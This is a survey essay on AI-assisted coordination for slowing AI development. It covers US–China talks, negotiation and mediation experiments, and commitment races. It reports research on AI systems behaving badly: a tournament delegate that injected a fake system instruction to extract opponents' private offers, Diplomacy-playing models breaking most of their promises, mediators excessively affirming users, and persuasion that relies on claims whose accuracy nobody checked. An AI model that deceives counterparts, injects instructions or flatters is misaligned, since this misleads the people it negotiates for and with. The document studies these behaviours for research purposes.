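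### Washington and Beijing

The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, hoped that American and Chinese officials would discuss the pace of AI development when they met in September 2026. It proposed five outcomes for the meeting: an emergency line for AI incidents, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a regular working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents about losing control of the technology.

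Trump and Xi Jinping agreed later that month to set up an alert channel, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

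The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying, more generally, that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

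In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his preferred abbreviation for AI.

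The two governments have therefore accepted an alert channel and a principle about weapons, neither of which slows AI development. A consultant at the Shenzhen summit told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, could build trust. The alert channel might do the same for AI, and would give each side some practice deciding whether to believe the other's warnings.

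Beijing's position is harder to judge. In early September, China's state broadcaster published a post that many observers took as a list of conditions for the talks. It asked the United States to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and to prove that any rules would bind American companies too, for example through independent audits. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has nearly met the second condition. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028.

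Of the cases on record, this is the best candidate for a deal that analysis might help find. A good analyst could have told Washington that it would give up little by meeting one of Beijing's demands, and a good drafter could have worked on the definition needed for the other. Whether Beijing would have accepted the result is unknown. It may have picked demands that it expected Washington to reject. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, also notes that Chinese writers define losing control of AI in many different ways.

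### What seems to have been missing

| Attempt | Probably missing | Why this could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summits, 2023–2025 | American wish to agree, after the change of government | The texts asked for too little to test anyone's wishes |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Proof that rivals would stop | Anthropic might have kept going even with proof |
| July letter | Terms | The signatories couldn't speak for their companies |
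| Amodei's second step | Legal permission and proof | Companies that endorsed it may not have wanted a binding pace |
| White House accord | The government's wish for binding rules | The companies may have settled happily for less |
| US–China limit on pace | Washington's wish to agree | Washington says it would be cheated |

Attempts that involved the US government failed for reasons AI could do little about, at least while US leaders thought the danger was small or the US lead too valuable to give up. Attempts among the companies stalled over terms, proof and legal permission, where AI could help more. This is encouraging for a company that wants to build an AI mediator or inspector, but companies can't legally agree on a pace of development without help from the US government, which doesn't want such an agreement.

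The last row is the most open to dispute, because distrust and unwillingness look the same from outside. But a government held back only by a lack of proof that the other side would comply would probably have pushed for inspections. The American side instead proposed alerts and shared testing practices, and Reuters reported before the September talks that the Americans wanted AI companies to "police themselves".

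### Replies to the sceptics

What governments and AI developers want can change when their beliefs do. The Trump administration took office opposed to regulating AI, but by September 2026 it had set up what the Center for American Progress calls a secret, de facto licensing system for advanced models and had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that people might lose control of superintelligence, two months after Zuckerberg had seen no need for a joint slowdown.

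Alarming events probably did more than analysis to bring this about, but analysis can still determine who learns from an event. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks the United States could influence China a great deal by honestly showing what it has observed, and the Center for American Progress suggested opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. An AI analyst would be well suited to reading the 70,000 messages between agents and working out what the agents were trying to do. Chinese experts could run their own analyst on the same messages, so they wouldn't have to trust an American summary. But Trump made his "HOAX" remark about two months after the attack, when his own government's experts were available to explain it.

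Another reply is that verification changes what each side can expect from a deal. In Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt, if restraining alone costs a state 20, Washington should restrain only when *p*, the chance that Beijing does too, is above about 72%. If an inspector reported cheating within a day, Washington could resume before it fell far behind. Suppose this reduced its loss from 20 to 2. It should then restrain when

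$$10p - 2(1-p) > 2p + (1-p),$$

which means whenever *p* is above about 27%. A fairly suspicious government could accept those odds. Fast detection can even turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, if it cuts the profit from a secret sprint below the value of mutual restraint.

This answers Bessent's stated objection, provided that both governments trust the inspector and can respond quickly. It doesn't help with a government that would rather win the race than have a pause that everybody keeps. The advocates' best evidence that such governments are rare is that almost nobody wants a catastrophe. The Center for American Progress applies this argument to Beijing, since a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It argues that the two governments can begin serious talks without trusting each other, as long as they have a shared interest.

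The Center thinks Chinese leaders probably fear an American company's rushed model more than anything their own companies might build. If so, Beijing wants the Americans to slow down. Many Americans regard Chinese models as the dangerous ones. Two governments can both fear a catastrophe and each conclude that the other should stop, and some people would risk a catastrophe anyway to prevent a rival country from winning. An AI analyst would help if it could convince each government that its own country's systems were dangerous too. Officials and companies on both sides have reasons to keep that information from their leaders.

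### The internet's example

People expected the internet to improve coordination as well. In the early 1990s it partly did, among users who cared about their reputations and kept up informal rules of good manners without any central authority. Later, social media companies found that outrage kept people on their sites, and they designed their products accordingly. The technology could still help people cooperate, but the companies earned more from outrage.

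AI tools for coordination could go the same way. Companies already have commercial reasons to build models that flatter their users, and a flattering AI analyst would tell a government that it is winning. Those who can pay for the most computing power would also get the best advice. In a slowdown, the best AI mediators and analysts would probably come from the same companies they were supposed to help slow down.

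Poleg quotes another writer, Timour Kosters, who says the internet made it easier for people to find one another but not much easier to compromise or allocate sacrifice. Kosters hopes that AI agents may do better. The July letter illustrates the problem. More than 1,300 people from rival companies signed it, but it didn't say what pacing would consist of. An AI could have drafted a dozen detailed versions within hours, but somebody would still have had to choose which company gave up the most, and the employees who signed had no power to make that choice.

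## Experiments with AI negotiators and AI mediators

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same negotiation many times and change only the AI, which a foreign ministry can't do. They have had language models bargain over chairs, refunds and rental contracts, and mediate between people who disagree. A few have tried games that look more like treaty-making. The participants are mostly students, paid volunteers or other AI models, so the results are better evidence of what the models can do than of what governments would do with them.

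### A tournament of delegates

In the largest experiment, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for AI delegates, which then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. In one scenario, a buyer and a seller haggled over a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss. In the other two, a landlord and a tenant negotiated a rental contract, and a recruiter and a job candidate negotiated terms of employment. In these two, the delegates could give way on one issue to gain on another. All the delegates ran on the same language model, and only their instructions differed.

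AI delegates whose instructions emphasised warmth reached more deals. Dominant delegates got better terms when they reached a deal, but created less value for the two sides together. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one entrant's delegate that was told to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. It did badly because other delegates kept walking away.

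The overall winner prepared before every negotiation by ranking the issues, considering what the other side might want, and setting a point at which it would walk away. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked near the top for both joint value and its own share. A different delegate claimed the most value, but did so by cheating. It sent opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening to final, and promised that it wouldn't see the answers. Opponents that obeyed revealed the private information that, on Fearon's account, makes bargaining hard. A human ambassador would not fall for this, so a government would need to know that its AI delegate wouldn't either.

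The finding about warmth is a correlation. People who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones, and every delegate was facing copies of one model, which may have been unusually receptive to politeness. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds in Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal, because that side will put up with rudeness. Washington and Beijing both think they have an alternative they can live with, so courtesy might help keep their talks going, but it wouldn't give either of them a reason to stop racing.

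### When one side has the better model

The tournament couldn't show what happens when one party's model is stronger, as is likely between two countries. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week without checking back with them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time.

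For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one version of the experiment, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. People with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, and rated their deals as no less fair than the others did. The participants were a small group of volunteers using their own employer's models. They did hand over the goods afterwards, which is rare in these experiments, but only for a version in which everybody had Opus, so the unequal deals never took effect.

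In simulated shopping, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise found that larger models of the same family got better deals as both buyers and sellers. The seller's model affected the outcome more than the buyer's. In the 1,049 games in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one agent asks for something that another holds, and every agent plays both roles against every other. The holder's model seems to have decided most outcomes, and rewording the request made little or no difference. This is mildly reassuring for the weaker side in a slowdown negotiation. Each government holds what the other most wants, such as access to its data centres, and could protect itself by choosing an AI delegate that is good at refusing, though two such delegates might never agree on anything.

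*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, is the most relevant study of AI delegates with unequal capabilities because one of its three games is treaty bargaining. The other two are dividing up items and jointly deciding how to spend a budget. The study ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, varying the agents' capability, their number (up to ten) and how far their interests conflicted. More capable agents increased the total gain but also took more from weaker ones. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models. Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably get it a better deal.

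*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, an April 2026 thesis on the same research, uses the Nash bargaining solution as its benchmark for a fair deal in the diplomatic game. This is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. In the earlier example, the pause has to last between 12 and 18 months. Suppose each side values every month in that range equally. A pause of *t* months is then worth 18 − *t* to Washington and *t* − 12 to Beijing, and the product is largest at 15 months, where each gains 3. If Washington's stronger delegate gets the pause down to 13 months, Washington gains 5 and Beijing 1.

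Beijing still does better under the lopsided deal than with no deal, but by a smaller margin, so a smaller change in circumstances or in its views could lead it to leave. If Beijing later decides that any pause shorter than 14 months is worse than none, it will still want to keep a 15-month agreement but will have a reason to leave a 13-month one. A government that cares mainly about making the slowdown last should therefore not want its delegate to win by too much.

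It isn't clear how large this problem is in treaty bargaining. The thesis reports the strongest signs of exploitation in the diplomatic game and in dividing items, while the abstract by Zhang and colleagues says treaty bargaining absorbs gaps in capability more stably than the other two games. The two results may reflect different measures, such as the size of the unfairness and how quickly it grows with the gap. Until someone explains the difference, neither is much of a guide to how a Chinese delegate would do against an American one.

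### Delegates that agree too easily

Models have become competent at ordinary bargaining. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used cases from a negotiation course at an elite business school and found that GPT-5 matched or beat the school's trained students. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also tested how quickly agents reached deals, having them bargain over supply contracts while one side had private information. Perfectly rational bargainers would settle within two rounds whenever a deal could benefit both, so longer talks count against an agent. Delay would be harmful in slowdown talks too, because AI development would continue while the delegates bargained.

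AI negotiators sometimes reach agreement when they shouldn't. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), five frontier models played buyer and seller against each other in 15,000 negotiations. The models sometimes accepted deals that left them worse off than no deal, and failed to walk away when no price could have suited both sides. If no terms for an AI slowdown would suit every party, a government needs its AI delegate to report that, because the government will repudiate or quietly break a treaty the delegate signs anyway.

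Models also struggle to find package deals, the task that makes AI attractive in diplomacy. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side valued. The agents understood it and often responded to it in their offers, but didn't reliably ask for something they valued highly in return. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Between governments, this would reward whichever side opened with the most extreme demand, and both sides would soon learn to do that.

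Better strategists might not reach more agreements. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several frontier language models and custom-built Bayesian agents, which are programs that bargain by explicitly calculating probabilities. The Bayesian agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, which the other players often rejected. The people and the language models did about equally well, and the models' offers were cautious. In the earlier example, Washington does best by demanding $60 and accepting a 25% chance of a race, so a perfect delegate would do the same. Current models may therefore agree readily in part because of a caution that developers will train out of them. However, Zhang and colleagues found that more capable agents increase the total gain, so it is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

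### Games that resemble treaty-making

Most of these experiments end with a single deal that settles everything. Humanitarian negotiators consulted for *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) said that real agreements often grow from a series of smaller ones between two or a few parties, each of which limits what can come next. Benac and colleagues therefore built games in which players make binding promises one pair at a time and receive their payoffs only at the end. Some of the games come from the position papers of a climate negotiation exercise.

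The order of promises matters most when a goal is all-or-nothing. Suppose a slowdown requires three promises: a cap in the United States, a cap in China, and the admission of inspectors. Washington gains 9 from the full slowdown and loses 2 by making its own promise. If each promise brings a third of the benefit, Washington has a net gain of 1 from going first. If the benefit comes only when all three promises are in place, Washington loses 2 by going first and gains nothing until the others follow, so a negotiator that looks only one step ahead will refuse to go first.

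Benac and colleagues compared several automated strategies, none of them language models. One considers only the immediate payoff, another is cautious about exposure to bad outcomes, and another accepts early losses to secure progress. No strategy did best in every game. Every player knew what all the others wanted, and no one could withdraw a promise, so the experiment leaves out both of Fearon's main obstacles. It tests only whether a negotiator can plan a sequence of deals. Talks involving two governments and half a dozen AI companies would need that kind of planning.

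*Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) simulates talks modelled on negotiated rulemaking, an American practice in which an agency asks the affected parties to negotiate a rule before it adopts one. A simulated negotiation succeeds only if the parties formally accept a text, so it fails if their proposals converge but they keep making counteroffers. The United States and the Soviet Union were in that position in their talks on nuclear testing in early 1960. In the simulations, an authority decides whatever the parties leave open. No authority can do that for the United States and China, but a government could do it for its own AI companies by telling them that it will set the pace of development itself if they don't propose one. This would also avoid the antitrust problem of a private deal between the companies.

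*TradeWar* (2026) simulates trade bargaining directly, with language models negotiating in a stylised, anonymised setting. It states that the simulation is not meant for recommending policy or predicting what real countries would do. The same caution seems right for all of these games.

### The Habermas Machine and its successors

In 2024 Tessler and colleagues published in *Science* an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write down their opinions on a question. One language model drafts statements that the group might share, and a second predicts how far the participants would endorse each draft. The participants criticise the result and the system revises it. In what *Habermolt* (2026) describes as a large British study, the system's statements were compared with statements by human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with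 LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, and that these took account of dissenting views instead of only repeating the majority's.

The figure would have been about 50% if the two kinds of statement had been equally good, so the advantage was modest. An AI mediator that matches a human one is still useful when it can serve hundreds of groups at once. It is less useful for negotiating a slowdown, where the few parties can afford any mediator they like.

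Agreeing on a statement is also much easier than agreeing on a deal, because nobody has to give anything up. A system that looks for the text with the most predicted support might well produce a statement like the declaration governments signed at Bletchley Park, rather than a deal. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests having the system state what the group agrees on, what it still disagrees on, and therefore what to discuss next, which would help diplomats more. American and Chinese officials could use something like this to compare their definitions of losing control of AI.

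Critics of the Habermas Machine have mostly objected to its goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never thought discussion should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may undermine people's freedom to reason together. Another critic, Palomo Hernández, argues that the choice of what to optimise, and of how to combine opinions, already contains a view of what deliberation is for. A state would raise the same issue by asking who trained the model that predicts what it will accept. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform participants, and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If a government races to develop AI because it underestimates the danger, a mediator of this kind would look for an agreement without correcting that mistake.

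*Habermolt*, a successor, gives each person an AI representative that deliberates for them, because the original still required people to read, write and come back as the discussion developed. This saves people time, but like a human delegate, the representative can misjudge what its principal would accept. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes an AI-supported dialogue process with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They had far more at stake than paid volunteers, but peacebuilders already want a settlement, and a mediator has to bring in the people who don't.

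### Mediators in disputes

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports a controlled test of mediation in which the two sides had something to trade. In the test, 164 people played an online seller in an angry dispute with a buyer, always played by an AI, who believed the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey. Some sellers had no mediator, some had a human mediator recruited from the same website as the sellers, and some had an AI mediator that ran on versions of GPT-5.

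Both sides could gain from a trade because they cared about different things. On average, sellers gave 39 of their 100 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to getting the buyer's bad review removed, while buyers gave 57 to the refund and only 14 to keeping the review. On these two issues alone, a full refund in return for removing the review is worth about 87 points to the pair combined, while refusing both is worth about 53. The AI mediators suggested significantly more trades of this kind than the human mediators and were better at reducing negative emotion. There was only marginally significant evidence that they helped the parties gain more in disputes where there was more to trade.

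The human mediators here were novices, and both they and the AI could see each side's points. A mediator between rival governments would have to get this information from parties with reasons to misstate it. The points were also unstable. When Hale and Gratch asked the sellers for their priorities again after the dispute, the new rankings matched the old ones only moderately. Governments probably revise their priorities during talks too, so a mediator that found the ideal trade for their earlier priorities might be no help.

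Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, compared an AI with professional mediators, but only at preparing people for a negotiation over several issues. Participants trusted the AI about as much as the professionals and felt about as confident of reaching a good agreement. The AI's error in inferring their preferences was 36% lower. At first the AI too often affirmed what people told it, but rewriting its instructions cut excessive affirmation from 36.6% to 16.8%, about the level of the human mediators. This fault would be dangerous in an adviser to a government, and the fix was simple. The measures were short-term and mostly self-reported, and the experiment didn't establish whether better preparation led to better deals.

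*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) uses language models instead of people as the parties to legal disputes. With one model, mediation succeeded 18% of the time when the parties stuck to a competitive strategy and 44% when they could change strategy during the mediation. A simulation of Washington and Beijing would also have to assume how stubborn each side is, and that assumption might determine the result regardless of what the mediator proposed.

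General chatbots have done worse when people ask them about real conflicts. IFIT, an organisation that works on peace negotiations, tested six leading models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and reported in July 2025 that they gave dangerous advice without first doing basic checks that any human mediator would consider essential. Part of the difference is probably that the better results above came from systems researchers had set up for mediation. The models have also improved since IFIT's test. But an official in a hurry is more likely to use a general chatbot than a purpose-built mediator.

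### What to measure for a treaty

Much of this research depends on scoring. In the negotiation games of Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, for example, several parties bargain over several issues, and each deal is worth a number of points to each party. The sum of the parties' points, called joint gain, is the best measure of whether an AI has found trades that people would miss. Joint gain is less useful for judging a treaty because no government has a table of points for a pause or an inspection. If officials write one and get it wrong, the AI will optimise for the wrong thing.

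Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a deal is good, as the people represented by Haiku showed. It still matters for ratification, because US senators will vote based on what they believe about a treaty. But a government pleased with a bad deal will probably become less pleased when its own analysts review the terms. How the parties divide the gains therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it affects how much can change before one of them wants to leave.

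These studies don't measure whether the parties keep the deal, which matters most for a slowdown. Sellers in the jersey dispute finished within one conversation and could earn at most an extra $3 from it. Nobody could cheat in secret or be overtaken while keeping a promise. Peace mediators spend much of their time on these problems. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Mediation*, which draws on a workshop held with the Doha Forum, lists confidence-building, predicting who will try to wreck a deal, and finding ways to verify compliance among their core tasks.

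The failures in these experiments probably carry over to diplomacy better than the successes do. A delegate that reveals its final offer for a chair because somebody asks in the right format can't keep a government's secrets either. Skill at bargaining for a chair, however, might not be enough when the other side has an army, spends months preparing and has its intelligence agencies study the delegate for weaknesses. Some of the failures will also be out of date, because the tournament took place in February 2025 and models have changed a great deal since.

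A more useful experiment would give former officials from both countries confidential instructions for a slowdown negotiation and assign some groups an AI mediator, some a human one and some none. Some of the instructions should rule out any deal that both sides would accept, to test whether the AI can identify such cases. Teams that signed a deal would then run simulated AI programmes for several weeks, with a cash prize for whoever finished ahead and an opportunity to cheat that the others might not detect. The prize would be trivial compared with a decisive military advantage, but the organisers could still see whether AI-mediated agreements lasted longer than the others.

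## Models and simulations of coercion, deception and commitment races

A delegate that works out how long a pause Washington would accept can use that knowledge to find a deal or to press Washington for concessions. In the earlier example, Washington would accept at most 18 months and Beijing needs at least 12. A mediator that knew both limits could propose 15. If Beijing's delegate alone knew Washington's limit, it would demand 18 and refuse anything shorter.

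Other negotiating skills can also be used to make threats. Any method a government uses to bind itself to a promise can also bind it to carry out a threat. An AI delegate that understands what evidence would convince the other side can use this to prove a true claim or to make a bluff believable. Forethought hopes that using AI to search for coalitions will uncover new agreements, but the same search could also break up existing ones. Suppose three countries keep a pause that is worth 4 to each of them, and it collapses if one leaves. A fourth country that wants the pause to end only has to pay one member slightly more than 4, and the same software would identify which member would accept the least.

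### The race to commit first

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that bargainers can gain by limiting their own choices. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must then swerve or crash.

Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating the terms of a slowdown. Each can bind itself to a tough demand, for example by giving its delegate instructions that nobody can change. Washington's payoff comes first in each cell.

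| | Beijing stays flexible | Beijing binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington stays flexible** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Washington binds itself** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two flexible governments compromise, and a flexible government yields to a bound one. If both are bound, the talks fail and they race. If Beijing binds itself with probability *p*, Washington gets 4(1 − *p*) by binding itself and 3(1 − *p*) + *p* by staying flexible. These are equal when *p* is one half. In other equilibria, one side always binds itself and the other always yields, but each government would want to be the one that binds. If neither can see what the other has done and nothing singles one out as the leader, each binds itself half the time. A quarter of their encounters then end in disaster, and the average payoff is 2, compared with 3 if neither could bind itself.

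A worse disaster makes both sides more careful, but only if they know how bad it is. If the bottom right cell were −8 instead of 0, each would bind itself only one time in ten, and the average payoff would be 2.8. But if both believed it was 0 when it was really −8, they would still bind themselves half the time, and their average payoff would be 0. An AI analyst that corrected this mistake would be very useful.

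Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AI systems could get caught in a commitment race. An agent that cares only about the consequences of its choices will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and will give in to threats it believes. It therefore wants to commit itself before it learns what the other side has committed to. Kokotajlo stresses that clock time doesn't decide who is first, because an AI that accurately predicts its rival's commitment has to give in, like a driver in a game of chicken who sees the other throw out the steering wheel. So an AI might do better to commit before thinking much about its rival, but that is when it is most likely to choose a bad commitment. This is awkward for governments that want AI analysts to understand the other side as well as possible.

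Kokotajlo's example involves two AI systems that each bind themselves to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose Washington and Beijing can divide 10 units of benefit, but Beijing can't use more than 5. The Nash solution gives each side 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Washington 6.67 and Beijing 3.33, because the most Washington could gain is twice the most Beijing could. If Beijing's delegate insists on the Nash solution and Washington's on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to 11.67, and both will consider the resulting fight a defence against bullying.

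More intelligence wouldn't necessarily solve this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might not have resolved the Cuban missile crisis. Several rules for dividing gains are reasonable, but each favours somebody, and choosing between them is another bargaining problem. People who grow up in different places already differ on what is fair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers were usually 42% to 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across 15 small-scale societies. AI systems that rival countries train separately could differ in the same way.

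Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem, because many capable agents might see the danger and discuss what would be fair before binding themselves. An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, suggested that each AI avoid simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

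### What language models do in war games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and they may break their promises. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program and played at a human level. Meta's researchers described it as largely honest because they had trained it to write messages that matched its planned moves. Critics pointed to games in which it broke promises and argued that it had planned some of the betrayals.

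Part of this dispute is about what counts as deception. A player who sincerely promises not to attack, and then finds a better move, has broken a promise without lying. The difference hardly matters to a government that relied on the promise. Cicero's victories may also be weak evidence about persuasion, because a 2024 analysis attributed them mainly to better strategy rather than better communication.

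Players can also coerce each other without words. Meta also built Diplodocus for a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a game in which Diplodocus entered one of Austria's home territories early, which players often treat as an act of war. It later launched another successful attack and finished in a very strong position.

Newer general-purpose models can play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%, with the other two in between. The models broke about 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. A promise to slow AI development is also a promise to refrain from something, but the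 lower rate may not carry over to it, because a player who stays neutral in Diplomacy often gives up little, while a company that stops training its best model gives up a lot.

These figures probably overstate deception. Copies of GPT-4o judged which promises were broken, and they agreed with one another only moderately. They also counted failures to act as broken promises, though some models play badly and may not have meant to deceive.

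The games offer a few hints about how strong players treat weak ones. Kimi K2 was aggressive towards weaker opponents and restrained against stronger ones. Most models increasingly saw the other players as enemies as they gained territory. Devstral-Small, a small model playing as France, won 3 games out of 10 with ordinary instructions and 9 out of 10 when its instructions urged it to attack.

OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2 when players could not negotiate, but had no clear advantage when they could. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. This reluctance would be useful in a delegate if its government wanted a lasting agreement, but a government that wanted to win might train it out of the model.

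Communication also helped in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which ran 320 simulated games with four models. War broke out in 65% of the basic games, 42.5% of games in which the models could communicate, and 81.3% of games with more players. When the models knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. The parties to a fixed-period halt would therefore need to settle what happens afterwards well before the end date.

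In the nuclear crisis simulated in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflict came faster when both sides' threats were highly credible. No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew. At most, they reduced the violence. The chicken game, by contrast, assumes that a flexible side always yields. If a flexible Beijing sometimes resists, binding itself benefits Washington only if Beijing yields more than three quarters of the time. Otherwise, Washington averages no more than the 3 it would get from compromise. AI delegates that behaved this way would make extortion unprofitable, but they would also fight after threats that a cautious government would have given in to.

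A game's setup can also produce aggression. In the 54 matches of *Age of LLM* (2026), models negotiated constantly but almost never trusted each other, and ultimatums were the only form of diplomacy that led to victory. A rush to launch nuclear weapons dominated play, but the instructions urged models to pursue victory actively, and peace counted only as a draw. The board game *Diplomacy* likewise rewards conquest, so these experiments mostly test how models behave when somebody has to lose. Talks on an AI slowdown might go better if both governments believed they would lose a race, but about as badly if each expected to win.

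### Persuasion

AI can also persuade people without threatening them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. About eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, didn't significantly improve their performance.

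The advantage came from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were accurate.

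In the last experiment, each participant could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable.

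The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers about low-stakes questions, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators might do better. A foreign minister has advisers and can take weeks to reply, which removes much of the benefit of an AI's speed. The minister's own AI could also check the many claims a persuasive AI makes. Voters are easier to reach, and a government that wanted a treaty to fail in the US Senate could use AI to turn the public against it. The effect would only have to last until the vote. Fading effects matter more to someone who wants to persuade a country to maintain a slowdown for years.

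### Ways to make commitments safer

One proposed remedy is to make each side's commitment depend on the other's, as in program equilibrium. In the chicken game, Washington could bind its delegate to compromise if Beijing's delegate follows the same rule, and to make the tough demand otherwise. If Beijing adopts the rule too, both get 3. Beijing gets 1 if it stays flexible and 0 if it binds itself to the tough demand. This works only if each government can read the other's rule before either rule takes effect. If each can lock its delegate into demanding 60% of a disputed resource but needs a day to check the other's commitment, both can end up locked into demands that total 120%.

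The governments could also agree to disclose commitments before they become binding. This would prevent accidental crashes, but whoever disclosed first would get 4 and the other 1. A government that expected to be slower might prefer the blind race, which gives it an average of 2. In a fairer version, both governments would deposit their commitments with a third party, which would cancel any two that conflict and send the governments back to negotiate. If they then compromised, both would get 3. This works only if neither government can bind itself elsewhere, but a government could do that by secretly changing a delegate's instructions.

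The most developed proposal is the "safe Pareto improvement", which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. The parties replace the game they are in with a better one that they should play in exactly the same way. They don't have to agree on who would have won the original. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example with a harsher game of chicken:

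| What the two players choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the first swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Neither swerves | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives stay the same. If each refuses to swerve one time in six, which is an equilibrium of both games, the average payoff rises from about 2.7 to 3.8.

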